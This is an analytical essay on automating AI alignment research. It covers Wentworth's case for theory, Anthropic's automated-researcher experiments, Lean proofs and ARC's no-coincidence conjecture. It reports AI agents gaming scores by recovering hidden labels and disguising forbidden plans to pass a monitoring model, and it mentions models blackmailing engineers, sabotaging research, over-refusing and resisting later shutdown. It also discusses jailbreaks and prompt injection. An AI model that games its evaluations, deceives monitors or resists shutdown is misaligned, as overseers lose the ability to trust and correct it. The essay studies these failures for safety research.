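AI has improved a great deal since 2023, which makes the third premise more doubtful. A current model can explain why the client's lines are impossible and ask what she wants them for. The reviewer suggests training an AI to give correct answers and to explain them in the way most useful to its audience. Such an AI might soon teach the client what she doesn't know.

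The reviewer sees two difficulties. First, people can test whether an AI explains things well only on subjects they understand, so they may not be able to tell whether it still does so in alignment research. The AI might have learned to give explanations that merely satisfy people, much as the "human simulator" does in the vault problem. Second, a company reckless enough to build a dangerous system may also follow a reckless plan that its own AI recommends. The reviewer still thinks a very cautious developer could benefit from AI advice by taking one step at a time and reflecting at length on each proposal. The developer would also need strong protection against deception, which the reviewer says nobody knows how to build.

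A more honest AI would also help less than one might expect, because it could report its doubts but not the mistakes it had failed to notice. If it had learned from human judgements, it might well share the blind spots of the people checking its work. Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to come from "slop", poor work that looks plausible, than from scheming. Abram Demski finds this plausible in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), and Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that agents could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments without scheming.

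Another reader asks why people could not have the AI tell them which questions to ask. The reader suggests training several models in different ways and having them read one another's reasoning to catch harmful suggestions. Wentworth answers that choosing questions is mainly a matter of values, so this is much like asking the AI what people should do. People could rely on its answer only if they had already aligned it. He thinks adding more models does not help, because people have no reliable source of good answers for training any of them.

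Developers could instead train the AI to imitate human experts, but Wentworth thinks this works best when the experts are already close to a solution. He imagines asking a model to write the solution to alignment that he will have found by 2035. The model is much more likely to succeed if he has already worked out most of it. AI systems have since found proofs that no person had found, so they are not limited to imitation in mathematics. But a proof checker can tell whether a proof is valid, and nothing comparable exists for choosing questions.

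Wentworth's answer still seems too strong. People can use a suggested question without trusting its source. If an AI lists fifty ways a test of honesty might mislead them, they can investigate each one and learn something even if the list is incomplete or partly dishonest. However, they cannot be sure that the list includes the most important question. The third premise is convincing as a warning against relying on the AI's judgement, but much less convincing as a claim that an AI cannot teach people about alignment.

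### Failures that nobody notices

People who hire badly can often learn from the results, but Wentworth's fourth premise is that they cannot when nothing appears to have gone wrong. He considers better interfaces as a partial remedy. In a story he retells, pilots of one aircraft (he thinks the B-52) kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever looked identical to the flap lever beside it. A small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But someone first had to find out which mistake the pilots were making, and people who design tools for alignment research would also need to know which mistakes to expect.

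Researchers can deliberately cause a failure to test whether they would notice it. For example, they might train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask colleagues to find it. This lets them learn by trial and error, so the fourth premise is not true of every failure. However, the colleagues only practice finding the kinds of flaw that someone has already thought of.

Progress in AI capabilities is easier to measure than progress in alignment. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that developers can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity the world produces. They can also recover from a failure and try again. For alignment, they have only human judgement, which may be faulty, and they may not get a second attempt. The commenter thinks capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to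 automate, however much effort people put into automating alignment.

One reader of Wentworth's essay objects, as Leike did in 2022, that people who cannot recognise good alignment work would fail without AI too. The reader asks why the argument should favour human research. Wentworth replies that people who work on hard problems themselves get better at judging solutions, and can then outsource more of the work.

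An advocate of automation in the same discussion already does alignment research partly for this reason. The advocate adds that if today's researchers could succeed with much more time, they would also have a reasonable chance with help from many AI systems of roughly human ability. This might not hold if future work needs skills that today's researchers lack. The two sides are closer here than Wentworth's title suggests, since both want people to study alignment. They disagree mainly about how much people must learn before handing work over and how much they can learn while supervising it.

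### From understanding to crisp questions

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that people need crisp theoretical questions. The boss who trusted the reassuring answer needed to know that the model was only continuing a text. Anyone can learn that without a theorem or a formal definition of honesty.

Most of what the client asks for in the sketch is already precise. "Seven lines, all perpendicular to one another" names some objects and a property they should have, and anyone with a set square could test a drawing. But the request lacks the fourth part of a problem statement, a reason for wanting the answer, and the client doesn't know enough geometry to see that no drawing could pass the test. She could make her request more precise and still be no closer to what she needs.

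The argument for theory therefore also needs the premise that, for AI much smarter than people, the understanding needed to direct research and judge its results comes only from stating crisp theoretical questions and trying to answer them. If this were just one good way to gain that understanding, theory would be useful but not necessary.

The best argument for the stronger premise is that people cannot get enough practice. Doctors and engineers learn from cases, but Wentworth noted in 2023 that there were no AI systems significantly smarter than people to test, and he expected that it would probably be too late once there were. People would therefore need knowledge that extends beyond what they have observed, which a good theory can provide. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, his latest annual plan, he adds that engineering typically works well where people already have a solid theory of the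 foundations, and that trial and error is usually ineffective unless theory has first narrowed down what to try.

The same plan uses the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about how they are moving. After a short time, the only information that still helps to predict the gas is its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is true for any observer, however intelligent. A client who knows this can ask an expert for these three numbers and ignore a long report on individual molecules. Wentworth hopes to find similar results about the concepts that AI systems use.

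Stating a question exactly can also reveal that parts of a request conflict, as they do in the seven red lines example. Alignment researchers found such conflicts in their own requests, among the 17 properties of a good reasoner and between two requirements of the shutdown problem.

The objection to the stronger premise is that people can learn in other ways. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that automated experimental research could test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI work, such as scalable oversight. Researchers might learn which checks to trust by watching them succeed and fail on systems they can already build. History also supports theory less than Wentworth suggests. Engineers built useful steam engines for about a century before anyone had a theory of thermodynamics, and AI developers have made much of their progress by trial and error.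 But people could easily see when a steam engine had failed, so these examples are less reassuring if the fourth premise is right.

Some important notions may have no crisp theory. In the comments on the 2025 update, one reader compares looking for the formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy, which depends on many different ideas. Another points out that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, and that people get the figure from experiments or from a computer simulation of the molecules. If an AI system's goals are like this, researchers may have to rely on measurements and simulations, and a question simple enough to be crisp may leave out what they need to know.

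The weaker premise therefore has good support. Wentworth's argument does not establish the stronger one, because it does not show that experiments and practical experience cannot provide enough understanding.

### Wentworth's latest plan

Wentworth published the 2025 update around New Year 2026, and his view has changed little. He accepts that people will have to outsource some work to AI if powerful systems arrive soon. He still expects human understanding to be the main limit, because people will need it to tell slop from real progress, and he plans to keep working mostly on foundations until very late. But in his 2024 comparison with Christiano, he saw a significant chance that AI could successfully do most alignment work, though he did not expect this to usually work.

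Wentworth's plan is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably, find a good target among them, and redirect the AI towards it. He describes the search for the next major step as wide open. He asks, for example, why so many technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to dependency graphs, share the same basic form, and whether someone can prove that this form is general enough for all high-level descriptions. He has a rough idea of the objects involved, but not yet a precise statement of what the proof should establish. Most of the other questions on his list are at a similar stage. So in his own research, he has to understand a good deal before he has a precise question to give an AI.

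That could take a long time. In 2024, Wentworth and his colleague David estimated that they would need to be three or four times as productive to feel roughly on track. A reader of the latest update, who has not followed the work in detail since mid-2024, sees little progress compared with that estimate. The reader thinks the two researchers have moved too quickly from a few examples to a very general theory, and should first study particular concepts in much more detail.

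## Directing AI researchers by measured scores instead of theory

Many researchers at AI companies would choose a score that rises as a model gets safer and have a team of AI agents try things until the score goes up, rather than wait for the precise questions that Wentworth is looking for. This gives the agents a well-defined task even though nobody has a theory of agency.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike lists areas of alignment research that he thinks already have a measured score. For production models, the score comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Where no score exists, he suggests writing a marking scheme, letting agents optimise for it, and revising it until it is hard to cheat. A 2026 post, *takes on automating alignment*, urges researchers to try this approach first. For instance, someone studying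 which training data to remove could have agents maximise the drop in misalignment per data point removed.

### Recovering a performance gap

Anthropic published the first large test of this approach in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, worked on a problem that people will face when they train AI systems more capable than themselves. Their corrections will contain mistakes, and the system should learn what they meant without copying the mistakes. Researchers can study this today by having a weak model label examples for a stronger one. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

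PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's own performance, and the strong ceiling is the stronger model's performance after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the stronger model could get 80% with correct labels. If the stronger model gets 75% after learning from the teacher, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75. A model that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

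Wen and colleagues gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The agents could train and use the stronger model however they liked, run their own experiments, and share findings and code. They did not have the correct labels, but they could send their predictions as often as they wanted to a server that returned the PGR.

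Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. According to *takes on automating alignment*, people could probably have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but the agents' main advantage is that they can run so many experiments cheaply.

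One of their methods used the stronger model's internal grouping of the examples to select training data. It trained only on the half whose labels best fitted that grouping, for instance because similar examples had the same label, and scored 0.75. Several approaches worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail, and none of the methods they describe depends on a theory of agents or goals.

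The agents benefited from some human direction. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. A detailed workflow made them do worse.

The results carried over only partly to new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, where human-tuned methods scored about half as much. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on code. It relied heavily on the stronger model's first guesses, which were much poorer on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the score improved by half a point, which could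 have been noise. They tested only one method and suspect that they drew out the model's preferences too crudely.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the math task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They could also recover hidden labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the PGR rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

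Anthropic disqualified the entries that cheated. But agents that can run a test as many times as they like will also keep some methods that scored well on it by luck, so the scores on mathematics and code are better evidence than the 0.97.

Calculating the strong ceiling in the PGR requires the correct answers, which nobody has in the situation that motivates the research. The score can therefore only rank methods on problems that people can already solve. Wen and colleagues hope that a sufficiently general method could train AI systems to judge fuzzier research. To rely on such a method, people would need some reason to believe that it still works where they can't calculate the score.

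### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce bad behaviour directly. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), leaking private information and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model.

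Every method was a program that retrained the model in about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents could choose what the training rewarded, build their own data, and intervene in the model's internal activations. They could not use the test questions or have a larger model write the training examples. A monitoring model read the code before each run to enforce these rules.

The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed, which is the PGR formula with a perfect score as the ceiling. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n fractions and takes the nth root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary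 average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

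Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so on problems like these, the agents did not need people to tell them how to look for an answer. But people had still chosen the benchmarks, which determined what counted as an answer.

The improvements carried over much better than in the first study. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. The models also behaved better on almost every failure when audited with Petri, a tool that uses an AI to invent new scenarios to draw out bad behaviour.

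In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so they are weaker evidence than results from a test it had not seen.

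Much of this success depended on using several benchmarks. Anthropic's blog version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes what happened when agents used only one. The agents worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. They closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark they could see, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same failure, meaning the model got worse on one of them. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark also made almost no average difference on the tests they had not seen. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to predict which benchmark will produce lasting improvements.

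A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers foresaw this and measured refusals separately in the jailbreak experiment. On one benchmark, the methods they rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those they accepted closed 28.6%. Without the separate measurement, the agents would have delivered methods that scored much higher but made the model much less useful.

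The checks on general ability were less sensitive. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed because the check had too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

Cheating seems to have been a smaller problem than before. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, though some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the researchers could count only the cheating they detected, and they note that these agents were not trying hard to hide it.

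### What a better score can miss

Chen and colleagues at least had other tests to compare with. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when people train a model on cases that closely resemble the test. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas, and the researchers were trying to fix this.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and adding more data reduced it to about 1%. Training on cases like the test improved this score but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

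Kutasov and colleagues then tried training on conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These look quite different from the test, where the AI itself faces the temptation. They produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on the separate audit. An agent that saw only the original test results would have had no reason to prefer this method, except that it needed less data.

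Leike reports that the rate of this kind of misbehaviour has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 reached that rate because it was trained on such cases, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They consider this training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

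The researchers think training directly on the test makes sense when the problem is narrow, such as one particular jailbreak, but they judged the blackmail to be a symptom of something broader. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and the model seemed to treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This explanation came from experiments and some familiarity with how models are made. The researchers evidently needed to understand the failure better than the score alone made possible, but they did not need a theory of agency.

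A measurement may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* gives an example from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal calculations. A few years ago, researchers could often explain 40–60% of a behaviour, as measured by how well they could reconstruct it, and the results looked interesting. But what people cared about might have appeared only once they could explain 99% or more. The results were correct, but nobody had shown that they explained the part that mattered.

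The field changed direction partly because other researchers objected. If AI agents had produced a hundred times as many of these papers, the critics would have had far more to read and no better way to judge them.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument about behavioural tests. If a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour on any finite set of them is consistent with more than one account of its dispositions. Tests can still rule out some accounts, and researchers can make the tests harder to recognise. But adding more tests of the same kind may not help distinguish the accounts that remain.

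### Choosing what to hand over

*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* proposes five considerations for deciding which alignment research to accelerate with AI:

- How easily could the work produce plausible but empty results? The risk is greatest where people do not know what they should be measuring.
- Can many agents work on it in parallel, or does everything wait for one central problem?
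- Can people divide it into short sub-problems? AI systems will be able to do tasks that take a person a few hours before they can do tasks that take weeks.
- How quickly would progress help to align superintelligent AI? Some lines of research may try to solve a harder problem than necessary.
- Can AI companies easily see its value? They will probably control most of the AI labour.

Anthropic's two experiments do well on most of these. An agent can test a training method in minutes or hours, hundreds of attempts can run side by side, and every AI company wants models that don't leak private data. Agent foundations research is hard to do in parallel because researchers are often stuck on a central question they don't understand well enough to divide. According to the post, companies would also probably never devote all their automated research to infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of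 how agents should learn in a world too complex for them to model exactly, even if it turned out to be the best route to alignment.

Only the first and fourth considerations concern whether the research would do any good. The others concern whether it is convenient to automate, and a company could easily choose projects on that basis. If it does, most of the effort will go to work that can be scored, whether or not the scores track the most important problems.

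A good problem statement can also make theoretical work easier to divide among many agents. Nobody knows how to divide "find out what an AI knows" among a thousand agents, but under the rules of ARC's game, each agent could look for its own counterexample to a proposed training strategy.

### When the choice of score is a theoretical question

A score can replace a theoretical question when people can recognise the failure in individual cases, can test for it in several independent ways, and can tolerate finding out later that they missed something. Jailbreaks on today's models are a good example, and a definition of agency would contribute very little to work on them. A reader can usually see whether the model gave harmful help, and new jailbreaks provide new tests. If the tests prove too narrow, the developer can add more.

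Deception is less straightforward. The agents' benchmark counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says when asked neutrally. The best human idea and the best AI method both trained the model to stick to its neutral answer under pressure. This is sensible for a small model that knows the capital of Australia but names the wrong city when a user offers it a tip. But a model that gave the same false answer in both settings would pass. Whether the neutral answer reflects what the model knows is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Chen and colleagues class as hard to supervise. Choosing this benchmark required them to assume that it does. That assumption is probably safe for a model with two billion parameters, but much less safe for one that has learned which answers its trainers prefer.

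Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, similarly thinks the hardest part is turning a vague concern into a precise question. One of his examples is defining deceptive alignment well enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. In March he expected that over the next 18 months AI would make people perhaps twice as productive at this by suggesting definitions, but would not replace their judgement about which one to use. He admits there is little quantitative evidence about this kind of work.

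Much of evaluation design is practical. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, and Wen and colleagues balanced their coding labels so that a model could not guess them from the question's difficulty. The choice of score becomes a theoretical question when reasonable tests favour different methods and no safe experiment would settle which test to trust. This may be common with very capable systems because, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out, safe tests may not track what people care about.

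Corrigibility could become such a case. A company might score its models by how often they let someone shut them down in tests. Thornley's theorems are a reason to distrust this score, because a patient model could accept every shutdown in a short test and still give up something it values to influence whether it is shut down later. Researchers who knew the theorems could add longer tests that give the model a chance to do so, and AI agents could then work on the improved score.

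## What a checked proof settles and what it leaves open

Thornley's theorems can improve a test of corrigibility only if they are true and are about the right thing. Suppose an AI agent reports a new theorem, that every AI system meeting three stated conditions will let people shut it down, and attaches a proof that Lean accepts. Before a developer relies on it, four things have to hold:

- The proof is valid, so the conclusion really follows from the assumptions.
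- The formal statement has fidelity, so the Lean code states the theorem that its author meant to state.
- The definitions capture the intended notions. If a system "lets people shut it down" according to the definition, people who watched it would agree.
- The result has relevance, so it bears on the alignment of real AI systems.

A proof checker settles only whether the proof is valid. If a mistake in the code makes the three conditions contradict one another, no system can meet them all, and Lean will accept a proof of any claim about systems that do. If the definition requires only that a system leave its own shutdown button alone, it also covers a system that builds machinery that has no button. A theorem about agents with a fixed utility function may not apply to a chatbot.

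### How much a valid proof is worth

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and no paper for human readers came with it. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost 14 years to read one.

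Lean's users certified the proof the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how (Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of mathematics). Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same raw record of the proof's steps. Volunteers then ran this record through several checkers written in different programming languages, in case one had a flaw. Lean itself has had such a bug, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in a post for the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Two of the other checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

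Proofs in ordinary language are much less certain. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Three have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of those three came with Lean code.

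Formal proofs have also become much faster to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. This year Anthropic's system formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The main benefit of checked proofs for automated alignment research is that people do not have to trust the agent that wrote them. Even a scheming agent, or one that has learned to please its reviewers, cannot get an invalid proof past a sound checker, though it can hide a flaw in a persuasive essay.

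The checks do not explain the proof, though, and this may matter more in alignment than in number theory. They show only that the theorem holds under its assumptions, which real systems will rarely satisfy exactly. Someone who understands a proof about corrigible agents can see which assumptions the result depends on, and can guess what happens if a real system slightly violates one of them.

### Whether the code states the intended theorem

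Fidelity was easy to establish for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Volunteers copied it into a separate file and used two programs to confirm that the statement of Alpöge's theorem matched it.

A new statement has no such history. Buzzard gives an example of how one can go wrong. A line of Lean code states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. The statement compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this statement, and someone would eventually find out why. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because an agent can then prove it and the result looks like a success.

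The code may also prove something other than the paper's main theorem. According to the Xena post, 290 of the theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem at all. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

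Some short theorems rest on very long definitions. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines to state. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable here because mathematicians already knew what the answer should be, and a list with a group missing would have been false and therefore impossible to prove. A new theorem about corrigibility would have no established answer to compare it with.

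Lean can also check only mathematics that someone has expressed in it. As Degenne points out in *Can We Accelerate Formal Mathematics with AI?*, large parts of current research are still out of reach because nobody has formalised what they build on. Claims about how fast a computer can do something are particularly hard to prove in Lean. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example that if a computer can evaluate a yes-or-no function quickly, it can also quickly evaluate it on several simple combinations of inputs and report whether any answer was yes. The blog had earlier left this step out of a proof because it is so obviously true, but proving it in Lean is very complicated. According to an update to the post, OpenAI has since released a Lean proof of a major result of this type, so such proofs may be becoming easier.

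Developers can pay to have missing foundations formalised. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution, an AI safety startup, used agents to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem about replacing shapes that have sharp points or crossings with smooth ones. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. The company believes the formalisation will help automate research on why neural networks do well on examples they have not seen, and hopes this research will be useful for alignment. Lean can confirm the theorem, but whether the theorem helps with alignment depends on further theory about neural networks that the proof does not cover.

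### Correct answers of unequal value

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that remained open after his death, and AI developers now use a public database of them as a test. In 2026 one formal proof search resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A proof checker can confirm that these proofs are valid, but people must still check that the formal statements match the questions Erdős asked.

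Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical language rather than a formal one. One part writes a solution, another looks for mistakes and a third revises the solution, until the second part approves it or the attempts run out. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report running it on 700 open Erdős problems and having AI systems and human experts grade the results. It solved four open questions by itself. In other cases it gave a correct proof but had misread the question, which is the same failure as proving a formal statement that doesn't match the original question.

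Most of the problems Aletheia solved had been open for decades but turned out to be quite elementary. One that Erdős posed in 1980 was nearly identical to a problem on a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues left this problem out of their classification of results, and they do not claim that any of Aletheia's autonomous results is a major advance.

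AI systems have since solved much harder problems, but a problem can still be open either because it is hard or because few people have tried it. Mathematicians lose little when an agent solves an unimportant problem, but a company that counted solved problems as progress on alignment could become confident without good reason.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

ARC, which posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, has also stated a mathematical question specifically because it bears on alignment. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π rather than 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even if nobody could prove it.

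The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about circuits. A circuit C takes a string of 3n zeros and ones and returns a string of the same length. It is reversible if all its gates are, so its input can be computed from its output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

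- for every C with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1, meaning that V accepts;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

ARC also suggests building each random circuit from n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly assigned wires and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

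Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that scrambled its inputs completely at random. There are 2²ⁿ inputs ending in n zeros, and each would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is roughly

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and about a thousand of them should give outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none of them do is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

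Some circuits have the property anyway because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n zeros at the end of the input into n ones, so that output can't end in n zeros. The advice for this circuit could be that every wire passes through a gate that flips its bit. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some structure that short advice can describe, and that almost no random circuit has advice that would make the verifier wrongly accept it.

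The 99% makes the claim much weaker. With 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP means that if the "yes" answers to a question always have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, so do the "no" answers. The 99% version allows V to accept some circuits that do not have property P, as long as they are rare.

A reader also asked whether the 99% figure should cover only random circuits without P, since V has to accept every circuit that has P. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that either version would work, and that the two are equivalent if only a tiny fraction of random circuits have P. He thought ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the fraction were larger, because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

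ARC reached this wording after several attempts. In the first version, the coincidence was that a circuit with a single output bit always returned 1. But a verifier could test that without any advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Many random circuits also return the same bit for every input, so there was often nothing surprising to explain. A second version asked for circuits that never output a string of all zeros. Sampling a few inputs was no longer enough to check this, but random circuits still did not behave like random functions. Another version, about counting triangles in random networks of points and lines, turned out to be true for a relatively uninteresting reason.

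An AI could have proved a formal statement of the triangle version that exactly matched what ARC had written, and a proof checker could have confirmed the proof. The definitions of "coincidence" and "reason" in that setting would still have failed to capture what ARC cared about. ARC's researchers noticed this because they knew what they wanted the theorem for.

### What an answer would say about alignment

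The conjecture matters to ARC because a trained neural network also does something very surprising, which is to make far fewer errors on its training data than a random network would. ARC wants to explain this in terms of the network's internal structure, and the conjecture is a way to test ARC's belief that such explanations exist. ARC does not expect people to be able to understand the explanations, but wants to use them in other programs.

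One such program would do mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to tell whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons. In ARC's vault example, the explanation would cover how the network predicts a picture of the diamond in normal cases. It would not account for the same picture from a tampered camera, because the network would be predicting it through a different mechanism. A detector could then flag the output even though it looked ordinary.

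As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under a further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened version implies an arbitrarily stronger one. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) establishes when very wide neural networks with randomly chosen parameters have nearly independent outputs, and proposes these networks as a promising setting for the conjecture. However, developers are worried about trained networks rather than random ones.

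The conjecture may be impossible to prove. ARC thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. ZFC may be unable to rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance, however implausible that is. ARC still considers it realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works. An AI that found one would give ARC most of what it wants, but Lean could not certify that the verifier meets the conditions. People would have to judge the case for it by argument and experiment, even though the question is fully mathematical.

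A proof of the conjecture would show only that suitable advice exists, not how to find it. The advice might not point to any structure in the circuit, since ARC concedes that a verifier could rely on advice with no natural interpretation. Extending the result from circuits to trained networks would still require a separate argument. ARC's position would be much stronger if the proof supplied a verifier that clearly worked by recognising structure, because researchers could try to adapt that verifier to networks.

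A refutation would probably affect ARC's plans more. ARC writes that it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its line of research. That would help a small organisation decide what to work on for the next few years. But the counterexample might exploit a quirk of the conjecture's wording, and trained networks could have explanations even if some strange circuits do not. A refutation would also be very hard to find. Since NP = coNP would make the conjecture true, refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

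ARC's priorities have since changed. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) describe a new focus on estimating a network's average behaviour better than random sampling can, which they consider more concrete and more closely tied to useful applications. Their "matching sampling principle" is that for any computation with random input, a "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as sampling does. If this worked for the probability that a model does something catastrophic, developers could train the model to lower that probability without having seen a catastrophe. Anomaly detection is an optional part of this plan, as Winer (2026) sets it out in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

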